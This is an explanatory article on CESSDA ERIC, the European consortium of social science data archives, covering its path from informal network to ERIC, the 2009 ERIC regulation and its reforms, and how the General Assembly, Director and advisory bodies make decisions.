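# CESSDA ERIC: a shared European legal form for social science data archives, and whether it could host a broker of access to frontier AI models

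## What is CESSDA, and why did it become an ERIC?

CESSDA, the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives, links the national archives that hold survey and other social science data in European countries. It began in 1976 as an informal network, and the UK Data Service reported that it marked its fiftieth anniversary with a conference in Bergen, Norway, in June 2026. Since 2017 it has been a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a legal person that the European Commission sets up by decision at the request of several states, which then become its members. The Council of the European Union created this legal form in *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009). It lets states run a research facility together without first negotiating a treaty.

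Like any ERIC, CESSDA has members but no owners, although it is often described as "owned and funded by the members", for example in SND's *CESSDA*, the Swedish archive's page about the consortium. This is why Norway's Ministry of Education and Research compared an ERIC to a cooperative in its bill for a national ERIC law, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Lov om konsortium for europeisk forskingsinfrastruktur (ERIC-lova)* (2015). The members jointly govern and fund only a hub, which is CESSDA ERIC itself with its Main Office in Bergen. According to CESSDA's *Annual Report 2017*, that office had seven employees at the end of its first year, plus one person on secondment in Britain. Under the statutes, the ERIC's founding rules, the hub "shall not operate its own data archives". Each country funds and runs its own, and the preamble that CESSDA (2017) published describes building on these existing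 national services.

A service provider is the archive that a country designates to deliver CESSDA's services, such as GESIS in Germany or the UK Data Service in the United Kingdom. A member is a state that has joined the consortium, with a vote and a duty to contribute money; a ministry or research council usually acts for it. An observer takes part without a vote. The host country is where the ERIC has its official seat, and that country's law applies where EU law leaves gaps. An associated country is a non-EU country that pays into the EU research programme under an agreement with the EU. Norway is both CESSDA's host country and an associated country, which is a good part of why founding the ERIC took seven years from the first agreement to prepare one, in 2010.

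### What a data archive does

A social science data archive takes in data files that researchers and public bodies produce, describes them, preserves them and supplies them to other people. The description matters as much as the file, because a new user cannot interpret a column of ones and fives without knowing the wording of the question, the possible answers and who answered.

Peter Doorn, who chaired CESSDA's General Assembly (the meeting of the member countries' delegates), recalled in the foreword to CESSDA's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) that the first social science data archives began work in the early 1960s. They printed inventories of their files, took requests by telephone or letter, and posted magnetic tapes to users. He wrote that the core functions have stayed the same, and that several archives still supply data researchers gathered in the 1950s and 1960s.

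A researcher studying one country can often rely on a single national archive. It is harder to find out whether unemployment affects voting in the same way in Norway, Germany and Slovenia, because the surveys sit in separate catalogues, in different languages and under different access rules. The answers may also not be comparable, since one survey may record schooling in years and another by certificate. CESSDA's *Annual Report 2015* uses the term "data harmonisation" for turning such data into standard measures that allow comparison.

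No archive can remove these obstacles alone. A joint catalogue works only if all the archives describe their holdings in a compatible format, and a search in English finds Slovenian data only if somebody maintains the Slovenian entries in a shared thesaurus. The archives need common standards and somebody to maintain them, but they do not need to merge.

### An informal network, 1976 to 2013

The archives first organised themselves as a "council of data archives", and for a long time the C in the acronym stood for Council. By 2013 the network maintained a portal that gave central access to data from the member countries' archives, and it helped the archives develop standards and tools and train their staff, according to *Funding received for work within CESSDA ERIC* (Bengtson, 2013), a notice from the Swedish archive.

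As an informal network, CESSDA could hold meetings and agree on recommendations, but without legal personality it could not employ anyone, sign a contract or receive a grant in its own name. In 2011 the Swedish Research Council approved a modest one million Swedish kronor a year for CESSDA work, but the archive did not receive the money until 2013 because CESSDA did not legally exist before then.

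CESSDA won a place on the 2006 roadmap of ESFRI, the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures, where European countries plan shared research facilities, and it appeared on the 2008 roadmap as well. *Social sciences powerhouse*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's research results site, records that the listing led to an EU-funded preparatory project whose full title referred to a "major upgrade" of the old council. A roadmap entry could not create a legal person, though, and the ERIC form did not exist in 2006. The Council of the EU adopted the ERIC regulation in June 2009, partway through the preparations. On 29 June 2010, a day before the project formally ended, the participating countries signed a memorandum in Brussels on preparing a CESSDA ERIC.

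### What the planners wanted in 2010

The project produced a full set of draft statutes. Mills and Reeve, solicitors for the University of Essex, wrote them, and the project's management board revised and agreed them in early 2010. The version that CESSDA (2010) released is dated August of that year and is the best evidence of what the archives themselves hoped to get from the change.

They wanted a strong centre. A Funders' Assembly of the member countries would be the highest authority and would approve the budget, but it would need to meet only once a year. Between meetings, a Board of at most seven would control nearly everything. It would consist of two full members, one associate member, the Assembly's chair and up to three outside experts. The Board would propose the budget and set the annual contribution for each category of member. The ERIC established in 2017 has no such board.

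Full members would vote and pay the full fee. A country whose archive did not yet meet the standard would be an associate member. It would attend without a vote and start at roughly half the fee, with a timetable for catching up and a full member as its mentor. An affiliate class covered bodies that did not represent a state, such as charities, private organisations and other ERICs.

A long annex sets out the duties of full members, nearly all of which concern the archives. Each archive would have to use the same metadata standard (metadata is the structured description of a data set), adopt a common login for users, let the hub collect its catalogue records for a joint portal and make its data downloadable through common gateways. It would also maintain the shared thesaurus in its own language, share its software tools, contribute to harmonisation and, as far as national law allowed, help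 researchers reach government microdata, the records of individual people or households. The default for publicly funded data was free, open access, but the rights of the people in the data took precedence.

The planners also wanted to be able to enforce the hub's rules. The rules would bind every member, and each member would be responsible for its archive's compliance, so the hub would put pressure on an archive through the state that had designated it. After a breach, the Board could send a formal letter of concern to the member's national authorities, fine the member up to one year's fee, suspend it or expel it.

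Yet an annex on conflict resolution in the same document starts from the principle that the service providers keep their independence and that one of them may not want to join a particular initiative. An archive would have two weeks to object to a new initiative, after which the hub would treat silence as consent. An objection would go to the Director, then to the Board and then to the national member, and a member could opt out on "a reasonable and limited number of occasions". The drafters seem to have understood that the institutions they were binding already had their own funders, laws and habits, and that the network might lose the archives it most needed if it allowed no opt-outs.

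They left the location open. The draft names Brussels as the seat and applies Belgian accounting rules, both in square brackets. They did not yet know whether the host would be an EU state or an associated country, so they left the clause on value added tax blank, which later mattered a good deal.

### A company with one owner, 2013 to 2017

Norway offered to host CESSDA but could not yet host an ERIC. EU regulations apply directly in member states, whereas Norway adopts EU rules through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), which did not include the ERIC regulation. The regulation also gave associated countries weaker voting rights than EU states. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal to amend it, Norway in particular was ready to host or join a significant number of ERICs if it could vote on equal terms. The Council granted equal voting rights in December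 2013.

CESSDA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which Norway signed on 5 March 2013, sets out the interim solution. The signatories still thought an ERIC the most convenient form, but they could not have one in Norway "for the time being". Instead, the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research would found a limited company, CESSDA AS, to employ the director and sign contracts, and would liquidate it once the ERIC existed. The consortium would follow the statutes already prepared for the ERIC, with small adjustments for Norwegian company law. Norway already used this arrangement for its data archive, NSD, which had been a limited company under the same ministry since 2003. CESSDA became a legal institution at a General Assembly in Bergen on 18 June 2013, according to a notice from CESSDA (2013), and held its official launch that December.

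The Norwegian ministry held all the shares in the company and therefore all the votes at the company's general assembly. CESSDA's *History* is inconsistent about this, describing the member states' ministries as owning and financing CESSDA in one sentence and the Norwegian ministry as the company's sole owner in the next. The other countries each had a memorandum with the Norwegian ministry and took part through a separate body, the General Assembly of the consortium, where ministries and research councils set the budget and the formula for sharing costs.

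The ministry promised to appoint the consortium's elected board members as the company's directors and, if necessary, to use its votes to carry out the consortium's decisions as far as Norwegian law allowed. But the memorandum was expressly non-binding. Under its terms, contributions were voluntary and even the word "consortium" implied no legal obligation. The other countries had no votes in the company to overrule the ministry if it broke its promise, and the ministry had little recourse if another country stopped paying.

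In practice the company worked. By 2015 it had four employees, was coordinating a project under the EU's research programme and had chosen five of twelve proposed joint projects for funding. Membership grew from 13 countries at the end of 2013 to 15 two years later. The archives were also getting used to formal duties: Kvalheim (2014), in slides from the Norwegian archive, describes a first informal self-assessment of all members against the new requirements. The company could hire people and hold money, which the old network could not. But it could not give the other countries a legal right to decide or make anyone's obligations binding, the two issues that had filled most of the planners' pages in 2010.

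Norway had its own reason to support the ERIC regulation. In *Innst. 270 S (2014–2015)* (2015), the education and research committee of the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget) warned that without the regulation there would be discussion of moving the planned infrastructures to an EU country, which would rule out Bergen.

### Becoming an ERIC, 2015 to 2017

The 2013 signatories had expected an ERIC by the end of 2014, but they missed that date because the Norwegian legal steps took longer. The body that administers the EEA Agreement added the ERIC regulation to it on 20 March 2015. CLARIN's *EEA agreement now includes ERIC* (2015) reports that Norway's parliament consented unanimously on 21 May. CLARIN, an ERIC for language data, had been waiting for Norway to join as a full member. In September the Norwegian government proposed the act that would make the regulation part of national law.

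CESSDA began its application in April 2015, a month before the parliamentary vote. The procedure had two steps and took two years. The Commission adopted its decision on 9 June 2017, although CESSDA's own history gives 12 June as the day it received the status. On 9 June the Commission also founded ECCSEL ERIC, a consortium of carbon capture and storage laboratories based in Trondheim. According to CESSDA's *Two ERICs*, the two were the first ERICs hosted by an associated country.

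CESSDA AS ceased its activities on 30 June 2017 and CESSDA ERIC started the next day. The ERIC took over all the company's assets and liabilities except the share capital, and started with total assets of 27.6 million Norwegian kroner. Norway's education ministry, Kunnskapsdepartementet, closed the company and handed its responsibilities to the Research Council of Norway. Norway had been the company's sole shareholder and became one of the ERIC's fourteen founding members. The ministry had expected each member to have one vote.

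The membership changed with the move to an ERIC. Finland and Lithuania had been members under the company but were not founders of the ERIC, though Finland joined in November 2017 together with Portugal. Hungary became a founder, as did Slovakia, which had been an observer. Switzerland had told the other signatories in 2013 that legal reasons kept it from joining an ERIC for the time being, and in 2017 it changed from a member to an observer.

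## How do countries set up an ERIC, and what does the law give it?

CESSDA's fourteen founding countries followed a procedure that the Council of the European Union set out in a 2009 regulation. The regulation has only twenty-one articles. It has to cover a neutron source in Sweden, a network of ocean sensors and a group of data archives, so it sets a legal framework and leaves most of the detail to the statutes that each ERIC's founders write.

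Article 2 defines a research infrastructure broadly, as the facilities, resources and related services that scientists use for top-level research. Its examples include archives, collections, computing and software. An infrastructure can occupy a single site or be an organised network. Almost all the ERICs that existed by mid-2018 were networks, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2018). Some are a single legal body with facilities in several places. In others, including CESSDA, a central hub coordinates institutions that keep their own legal personality.

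### Who may be a member

Under Article 9, only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members of an ERIC. The states can be EU member states, associated countries or other non-EU countries. Universities, companies and charities cannot be members, so the regulation had no membership category for the private organisations that CESSDA's planners hoped in 2010 to admit as affiliates. A state can let a public body, a region or a private body with a public service mission exercise specified rights and carry out specified duties on its behalf, so research councils as well as ministries can act for CESSDA's members. The EU itself does not have to join.

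At least three countries must take part in an ERIC. One must be an EU member state, and the other two may be either member states or associated countries. Before an amendment in December 2013, the Council of the European Union's rules required at least three EU member states.

| Rule | Original text of 2009 | Since December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum membership | Three EU member states | One EU member state and two more countries, each a member state or an associated country |
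| Majority of votes | EU member states together | EU member states and associated countries together |
| Joining later | Member states on fair and reasonable terms; associated countries only with the approval of the assembly of members | Member states and associated countries alike on fair and reasonable terms |
| Changing the statutes | No special rule for EU member states | If an EU member state hosts the ERIC, a majority of its EU members must agree |

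The voting rule was the one that had troubled Norway. The safeguard for the EU side, in the last row of the table, does not cover CESSDA because an associated country hosts CESSDA. The consolidated text is easy to misread because the Council rewrote Article 9 but not the preamble, which still gives a minimum of three member states.

Third countries need the assembly's approval to join, do not count towards the minimum of three members, and cannot host the seat. Together with intergovernmental organisations, they must hold fewer votes than the EU and associated members. Few have joined. The membership table in the European Commission's *Third Report on the Application of Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2023) lists 357 member and observer places across all ERICs in April 2023. Qatar and South Africa held one each, and the United States, China and Japan held none.

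### What the founders send to Brussels

The founders submit one written application, in any official language of the EU, with four parts: a request to set up the ERIC, the proposed statutes, a technical and scientific description of the infrastructure, and a declaration by the host country.

The description must show that the project meets the five requirements of Article 4. The infrastructure must be necessary for European research programmes. It must add value to the European Research Area (the EU's project for a single market in research) and significantly improve its field at international level. European researchers must have effective access to it. It must help knowledge or researchers move around Europe, and it must help to spread and make use of the results of EU research. An applicant therefore has to show that the facility would be useful to European science, and not only to the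 world at large or to the governments that pay for it.

Article 10 lists what the statutes must contain. The "essential elements", which the Commission annexes to the decision that sets up the ERIC, are its tasks, seat, name, duration, winding-up rules and liability, and the basic principles on user access, scientific evaluation, dissemination, intellectual property, employment and procurement. Changing any of these requires a new Commission decision, made by the same procedure as the first. For other matters, including members' voting rights, the governing bodies and the data policy, the ERIC sends the amendment to the Commission within ten days of adopting it, and the Commission then has sixty days to object. Members can therefore change their voting rights more easily than the principles on user access.

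The host must declare that it recognises the ERIC as an international body for value added tax (VAT) and excise duty, and the Commission must reject an application without this declaration. The members set the limits and conditions of the tax relief in an agreement, which explains why the VAT clause in CESSDA's 2010 draft statutes was blank. An EU host would have applied the EU's own tax directives, to which the regulation refers, whereas an associated or third country must give the ERIC equivalent treatment in its own system under Article 9(6).

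### How the Commission decides

The Commission assesses the application with the help of independent experts, particularly from the field in which the ERIC will work. It sends the applicants the result and can invite them to complete or amend the application. It must also consult the ERIC Committee, where representatives of the member states and associated countries sit. The committee met three to four times a year up to 2018. Under the 2009 text, the Council had two months to overrule the Commission if the Commission went against the committee's opinion. A general EU law of 2011 replaced that procedure, and a qualified majority of member states in the committee can now block a draft decision, subject to an appeal.

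As Article 6 is worded, the Commission has a fairly narrow task. It sets up the ERIC if it is satisfied that the application meets the regulation's requirements, and otherwise rejects the application with reasons. It does not rank rival projects, and approval brings no money. A project does not need a place on the ESFRI roadmap, and two ERICs, one for Central European laboratories and one for radio astronomy, never applied for one.

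Much of the scrutiny seems to happen before the founders formally apply. The European Commission said in 2018 that its staff attended some of the founders' board and preparatory meetings, where they proposed compromises on governance, intellectual property and staffing.

An ERIC has legal personality from the day the founding decision takes effect, and the Commission must publish that decision in the EU's Official Journal.

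### What the legal form gives

Article 7 of the ERIC Regulation gives an ERIC, in every EU member state, the most extensive legal capacity that national law grants to any legal entity. Unlike the old CESSDA network, an ERIC can own property (including intellectual property), sign contracts, and sue or be sued, without registering a subsidiary in each country.

The tax relief lets an ERIC buy goods and services free of VAT and excise duty, within limits its members have agreed. Without it, when several countries fund a facility in one of them, part of every foreign contribution would go to the host country's treasury as VAT. The European Commission calls the relief an incentive to invest in infrastructure located in another country.

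The regulation also classes an ERIC as an international organisation for the purposes of the EU's procurement directive, so it can write its own purchasing rules instead of following the national ones. Those rules must still respect transparency, non-discrimination and competition.

Under Article 14, the ERIC is liable for its own debts, and each member is liable only up to the contributions it has provided. Members can agree in the statutes to a higher fixed limit or to unlimited liability. Unless they accept unlimited liability, the ERIC must take out insurance against the risks specific to building and running the infrastructure. The EU is not liable for the ERIC's debts. A finance ministry considering membership can therefore work out its maximum loss in advance, which it could not easily do with an informal consortium.

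The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes among the members about the ERIC, disputes between the members and the ERIC, and any case to which the EU is a party. For disputes with outsiders, such as suppliers, the EU's general rules on jurisdiction determine the competent court, and the law of the host country applies where those rules leave a gap. An ERIC's internal affairs are governed first by EU law, then by the law of the host country where EU law is silent or incomplete, and then by the ERIC's statutes and their implementing rules. If a CESSDA member stops paying, the others can seek a binding court ruling, which they could not do under the non-binding memorandum of 2013.

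### What the form demands in return

Article 3 requires an ERIC's main task to be establishing and operating a research infrastructure on a non-economic basis. An ERIC may carry out "limited economic activities" if they are closely related to this task and do not endanger it. It must keep separate accounts for them and charge market prices, or full cost plus a reasonable margin where no market price exists. The Council did not say how much activity counts as "limited". Industrial users usually want to pay a fee for confidential use, but the European Commission noted in 2023 that this does not comply with the rules for ERICs, which grant access based on scientific excellence.

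Article 4 requires an ERIC to give "effective access" to researchers from EU member states and associated countries, in accordance with the rules in its statutes. An ERIC may admit other people but does not have to, and it can set conditions for everybody. The requirement comes with no funding. The Commission found in 2023 that ERICs usually do not fund their access programmes from their regular operating budgets and depend largely on temporary project grants, which it called an important bottleneck.

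The Commission supervises an ERIC mainly through reports. Within six months of the end of each financial year, the ERIC must send the Commission a public report on its scientific, operational and financial activities, approved by its assembly. The ERIC and the member states concerned must also warn the Commission of anything that seriously threatens the ERIC's task. If the Commission finds signs of a serious breach, it must ask the ERIC or its members for an explanation, and it may then propose remedies. If they do nothing, the Commission may repeal the founding decision, which forces the ERIC to wind up.

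Under Article 17 the Commission has this last power but no lesser penalty, such as a fine. It has probably never used it, since all the ERICs in its counts of 2014 and 2018 were still on its list in April 2023. Its staff wrote in 2018 that once an ERIC exists, the Commission can act only when the members raise a problem or when something emerges from the annual reports. An ERIC's members mostly govern themselves, and the Commission's role is closer to registering ERICs than to regulating them.

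### Is the form "treaty-light"?

Countries can set up an ERIC without negotiating a new treaty. The European Commission argued in 2018 that, without this legal form, countries would have to discuss the best legal form again for every project, and national parliaments would have to debate each resulting international agreement. "Treaty-light" is a fair label in that sense, but an ERIC is not self-sufficient.

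The ERIC regulation is based on what is now Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU set up joint undertakings (EU bodies with the EU as a member) "or any other structure" that its research programmes need. All the member states ratified that treaty long before anybody drafted an ERIC's statutes. In doing so, they accepted that the Commission can create a legal person by decision, that a court can judge disputes about it, and that national authorities must recognise the result. *The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) as the New Normal*, by Rüffin, Cramer and Tiemann, calls the ERIC "a historically unprecedented framework" that gives research infrastructures legal personality under supranational law. On their account, the novelty lay in the kind of law that governs the body.

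Norway is outside the EU, so it needed a decision under an existing treaty, a parliamentary vote and a statute before it could host CESSDA. The treaty decision came in March 2015, when the joint committee that runs the EEA Agreement added the ERIC regulation to the agreement's Protocol 31, which covers cooperation outside the free movement of goods, persons, services and capital. The ERIC form is meant to avoid treaty and parliamentary steps like these, but Norway only had to take them once, and the carbon capture consortium in Trondheim could use the same legal basis.

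Other non-EU countries give a declaration instead. Under Article 9(5) they recognise the ERIC's legal personality and capacity and accept the rules on applicable law and jurisdiction, including the role of the Court of Justice, even though they appoint no judge to it. Under Article 9(6) they grant the ERIC tax and procurement treatment equivalent to what it receives inside the EU. The Commission wrote templates for these declarations in 2013, and by mid-2018 Israel and Serbia had each given one. Switzerland, an observer in CESSDA, published CESSDA's statutes in its official collection of international law, so the Swiss authorities evidently regarded them as more than the private bylaws of a foreign association.

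The Commission also proposed the ERIC as a possible model for international networks to the Global Science Forum of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The forum decided not to explore the model because it considered it too complicated. The Commission's account does not explain why, but one clear difficulty is that outside the EU no institution can found such a body by decision, and no court has jurisdiction over the members by default. The states involved would need a treaty to create such an institution and give a court jurisdiction.

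By 2023 the European Commission was again optimistic, writing that ERICs could become the legal instrument of choice for global research infrastructure if the legal and operational obstacles for third countries were overcome. The ERIC Forum, the network that represents the ERICs' common interests, has since surveyed all of them and interviewed some about how they work with these countries, for its *Best Practices and Recommendations for Procedures of Engagement with Third Countries*.

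### How many there are, and how long they take

The first ERIC, a survey of ageing called SHARE, appeared in the Official Journal in March 2011. There were seven by July 2014, nineteen by July 2018 and 26 by April 2023. The ERIC Forum's *The Role of ERICs in the 10th Framework Programme (FP10)* (2024) counted 28, and Agence Europe's *European Commission updates guidelines for supporting European Research Infrastructure Consortia* (2025) reported 31 in April 2025, with others in preparation. The number in late 2026 is probably a little higher.

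The form is widely used. In 2023 the Commission estimated total capital investment in ERICs at around €9 billion, and ERICs ran about 60 per cent of the 41 facilities that had moved from plan to operation through the ESFRI roadmap. Ten EU countries hosted at least one, as did Norway and the United Kingdom. The average ERIC had 14 members and observers. CESSDA had 23, up from 15 at its foundation, and this growth of 53 per cent was almost exactly the average for all ERICs.

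Set-up times are much less well documented. The regulation sets no overall deadline for an application, and neither the 2018 nor the 2023 report gives an average. CESSDA took about 26 months from the start of its application to the founding decision, but delays in Norway make it a poor guide to the normal case. The formal procedure can be quicker, since the SHARE decision came less than two years after the Council adopted the regulation. A reasonable guess, based on very few cases, is that a well-prepared group of countries would need two to three years for the formal steps and several more years beforehand to agree on money and location.

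### Complaints, and the replies so far

The ERICs themselves have criticised how the regulation works in practice. The ERIC Forum (2019) told an EU advisory group on the future of the European Research Area that member states were implementing the regulation in a "very fragmentary" way, which made ERICs harder to set up and run. The Forum said that national ministries still struggled with the concept and that several infrastructures had trouble enforcing their rights. Its examples were differing interpretations of the tax exemptions and the variety of employment contracts.

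The European Commission had conceded much of this a year earlier. The regulation applies directly in every member state, but bank clerks and tax inspectors still need to know what an ERIC is. The Commission reported uncertainty over whether an ERIC belongs in the chamber of commerce's register or the register of associations, which also affects the status of its staff. Where national law provides for no registration, it was unclear how an ERIC could open a bank account or complete a notarial act. The Commission's own administrative systems had no category for ERICs, so its grant offices were unsure whether to treat them as public or private bodies.

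The Commission blamed slow set-up mostly on the founders' circumstances. Countries set their budgets on different calendars, and the money has to be in place before anyone can apply. Because the form involves tax and procurement privileges, finance and foreign ministries have to approve it as well as the research ministry, and a project in health or marine science may involve still more departments. The Commission advised bringing in ministries and funding agencies from the beginning. It also published practical guidelines, which it revised in 2015 and again in April 2025. These measures are sensible, but they do not shorten any step of the procedure, and the 2018 report noted that preparing any large European infrastructure takes a long time, whatever its legal form.

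The most stubborn problem has been tax on contributions in kind. Many members would rather buy equipment and hand it over than transfer cash. In October 2014 the EU's VAT Committee, where national tax officials advise on how to apply the VAT directive, decided that such a purchase is exempt only if the national body buys in the name and on behalf of the ERIC, and that intending the equipment for the ERIC is not enough. That December the Council asked the Commission and the member states to make in-kind contributions easier, and the question returned to the VAT Committee's agenda in 2018. By 2023 little had changed. The European Commission reported that the exemption typically covers only what the ERIC itself procures and pays for in full, which for a network very often means the central office and its purchases in the host country.

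This restriction is serious for an ERIC that builds a large machine, but it matters less for CESSDA, because the hub buys little equipment and the national archives were always going to pay for their own. Still, the tax privilege covers only the Main Office, so an archive in Germany or Slovenia gains nothing from it when it buys a server. In 2023 the Commission proposed to remedy this without widening the rule, by describing more clearly which activities belong to the ERIC so that tax offices could apply the existing rule with more confidence.

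An ERIC is set up under EU law, but its staff are employed under the national law of the country they work in, so their pay, conditions and pensions differ. The Commission accepted in 2023 that this burdens the central offices, makes recruitment harder and severely hinders staff moves between sites of the same network. It recommended harmonising conditions as far as possible and suggested that members write suitable principles into the statutes. For projects with strong political support, it also raised the possibility of staff rules closer to those of joint undertakings. Few ERICs offer RESAVER, a common pension scheme for European research bodies. CORDIS records that ERIC Forum 2, an EU-funded project, is now developing a common contract framework.

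The limit on economic activity has received less attention than tax, although it may restrict ERICs more. Only a few ERICs regularly carry out economic activities, and the Commission suspects that uncertainty about state aid, tax consequences and the meaning of "limited" deters the others. It called for clarification in 2018 and for "further and specific guidance" in 2023, which suggests that little had happened in between.

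The reply has nearly always been guidance or encouragement to the members, and the law has not changed. One reason is that the Commission cannot change most of these things itself. Member states largely control tax and employment law, and all of them must agree to any change in the EU's VAT rules.

### Proposals to change the rules

Pressure for a legal revision has nevertheless grown. In December 2022 the Council invited the Commission to propose an initiative on how the framework might evolve. The Commission's report of August 2023 identified areas that needed work but contained no draft amendment. In a later concept paper, a group convened by ESFRI (2026) to review the framework separated long-term recommendations, some of which would need significant legal changes, from operational ones that would need little or no legislation. The group's priorities were staff mobility, closer integration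 of the national nodes, better links with industry and with newer bodies such as the European Digital Infrastructure Consortia, and stable funding.

In the same month, ESFRI asked for "targeted improvements to the ERIC legal framework" to be explored in a forthcoming European Research Area Act (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). The ERIC Forum's lobbying in 2026 was about the EU's next research programme. The forum wanted Europe to make fuller use of the infrastructure it had already built through the ERIC form (CESSDA, *ERIC Forum calls for stronger role for research infrastructures in FP10*, 2026).

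The Commission proposed the ERA Act on 2 December 2026, according to Mugur (2026), *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*, a report on a Romanian grants news site. The Act's main provisions include safeguards for scientific freedom, a strategic agenda of shared priorities and multiannual national research plans, according to *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement by EU-LIFE, an alliance of research institutes. The European Parliament and the Council can now begin to negotiate the text, and they will decide whether the final act changes the ERIC form. Until they adopt a change, the 2009 regulation, as amended in 2013, still governs every ERIC.

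## Who makes the decisions in CESSDA ERIC?

The ERIC regulation leaves voting rights and governing bodies largely to each consortium's statutes. Under CESSDA's statutes, the General Assembly of member countries takes the major decisions, and the Director runs the hub between the Assembly's meetings. The Scientific Advisory Board, made up of outside scientists, and the Service Providers' Forum, made up of the national archives, can only advise. The Commission published the statutes in the EU's Official Journal in July 2017, and CESSDA has since updated them without changing the rules on these bodies and their votes.

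### The General Assembly

Each member country sends up to two delegates and has one vote, regardless of its size or how much it pays. The delegates elect a Chair and a Vice-Chair from among themselves for two years. A new Chair leaves the national delegation and votes only to break a tie, and the country appoints a replacement delegate. CESSDA easily meets the regulation's rule on who must hold the majority of votes, since 17 of the 22 members are EU states.

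The statutes require one meeting a year, but the Assembly meets every six months, according to the *General Assembly* page on CESSDA's website. The Director, the Chair or half of the members can ask for an extra meeting. Countries must attend to vote and cannot give their vote to another country. The Assembly may accept attendance by video.

The majority required depends on the subject. Where the statutes set no special rule, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough.

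| Subject | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Budgets that do not raise the yearly fee; accounts and audit reports | Budget increases that raise the yearly fee; changes to the funding formula |
| Plans and rules | Operational rules for the archives' CESSDA work | Strategic plans; work plans; scientific, technical, administrative and intellectual property policy |
| People | Chair, Vice-Chair, Director, members of the Scientific Advisory Board and other committees | None |
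| Countries and archives | Approval of an archive as service provider; withdrawal of that approval | Admission of a member or observer; ending its membership or observer status |
| The ERIC itself | None | Proposals to change the statutes; winding up |

The table has an oddity. The Assembly can dismiss the Director by a simple majority but needs two-thirds to adopt the Director's work plan.

### How many votes it takes

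An ordinary meeting is valid if at least half of the 22 members are present. If only 11 attend and all of them vote, six votes carry a decision. If all 22 vote, a decision takes 12 votes, and the Chair settles an 11–11 tie. If fewer than 11 attend, the Chair calls a second meeting within three weeks with the same agenda. That meeting needs only a quarter of the members, in practice six. If it also falls short, the Chair alone may take urgent decisions, which the Assembly reviews at the first opportunity.

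Decisions that need a two-thirds majority have a higher quorum. Three-quarters of the members must take part, which means at least 17 of the 22. If exactly 17 vote, 12 votes carry the decision and six can block it. If all 22 vote, 15 votes carry it and eight can block it.

Abstentions lower these numbers, because only votes cast count under the statutes and an abstention is not normally a vote cast. If 17 countries attend and five abstain, eight of the remaining 12 votes are enough.

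The attendance rule can make staying away more effective than voting against. Suppose 12 countries want a higher fee and ten do not. If all ten opponents attend, the proposal fails, because 12 of 22 is only 55 per cent. If five of them attend, it passes with 12 votes out of 17. If four attend, only 16 countries are present and the Assembly cannot take a valid decision. The rule prevents a small meeting from committing every member, but it also lets six absent countries block a work plan that all the others support.

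One vote per country also means that the largest contributors have no veto. Norway and Germany pay special contributions far above the fees of most other members, but they would need six more countries to block a new funding formula if every member voted.

### The Director

The Director, currently Bonnie Wolff-Boenisch, is the chief executive, chief scientific officer and legal representative of the ERIC. The Assembly appoints the Director for five years and may reappoint them.

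Article 9 allows the Director to make "all decisions necessary for the operation of CESSDA ERIC". The Director also drafts most of what the Assembly votes on, including the budget, strategies and policies, and advises the Assembly on each membership application. Every year the Director reports on whether the archives follow the operational rules and recommends what to do about any that do not.

The Director has more influence than the formal powers suggest, since the delegates have little time together. CESSDA scheduled six hours for the Assembly's November 2022 meeting in Paris. The planners of 2010 wanted a Board, but the ERIC has only two advisory committees of Assembly members, one on remuneration and one on strategy. A Director who loses the confidence of most members can be out of office after one vote, but delegates who merely dislike a draft budget have to rework it at a meeting or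 send it back.

### The bodies that advise

The Service Providers' Forum gives the archives a formal advisory role. The Director must consult it at least once a year on future plans and technical matters, and must invite its comments on draft budgets, work plans and strategies before they go to the Assembly. The Assembly must also consult it before adopting operational rules for the archives. The Forum's advice is not binding, but it comes early, when drafts are still easy to change.

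The Scientific Advisory Board is meant to give independent advice. Under Article 10, the Assembly appoints four to seven experienced scientists from around the world to the board for three-year terms, renewable once. They must report to the Assembly each year and assess the services CESSDA offers to data users.

It is doubtful whether this Board still works as Article 10 intends. An undated web page from before 2025 lists it among the Assembly's committees, but CESSDA's *Governance* page lists only the Assembly, the Director, the Main Office and the Forum as managing the consortium. The *External Advisory Groups* page lists organisations instead of individual scientists, including SSHOC (a cluster of social science and humanities infrastructures), the ERIC Forum, and bodies concerned with data standards. Some of these groups are hardly independent, since CESSDA runs the SSHOC secretariat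 and its Director has chaired the ERIC Forum since January 2026. CESSDA may simply have left the Board off its newer pages. If it has let the Board lapse, the statutes no longer describe how the consortium gets scientific advice.

CESSDA did have an outside review in 2024, when ESFRI monitored it as a "landmark", ESFRI's term for an established infrastructure. CESSDA's annual report for 2024 describes a questionnaire on governance, management and impact, followed by a hearing with reviewers (CESSDA, 2025). The results were very positive, and the reviewers recommended that CESSDA keep assessing what its users need. Such a review examines some of the same matters as the Board, but it does not give the Assembly independent advice every year.

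### What the Assembly did in 2025

In 2025 the Assembly met in Bergen in June and in Vienna in November, according to CESSDA's annual report for that year (CESSDA, 2026). It approved work plans for the hub and six working groups for 2026 and 2027 and introduced a two-year budget. It also admitted Lithuania and ended Serbia's membership. Delegates heard about four EU projects due to start in January 2026 and discussed possible new ones.

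The work plans and both membership decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so even in an ordinary year the hub depends on three-quarters of its members attending. Decisions can also be slow. The two-year budget and a revision of the statutes were both on the agenda in 2024, but only the budget appears among the main decisions of 2025.

The Forum also met twice, in The Hague and Athens, and dealt with matters closer to the daily work: who should run and maintain CESSDA's shared services, who should chair the working groups, and which EU projects to select. According to the annual report, the Forum also agreed in autumn 2025 to turn a temporary task force on artificial intelligence into a permanent working group. The task force had 40 members from 13 organisations and had already drafted a plan for 2026 and 2027. CESSDA's *From new members to new frontiers* (2026), a news item about the report,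 instead credits the Assembly with approving the group. Both accounts can be true if the archives proposed the group and the countries confirmed it along with the work plans. The Forum cannot bind the Assembly, but in a case like this the countries approve something the archives have already designed.

### Who sits in the Assembly

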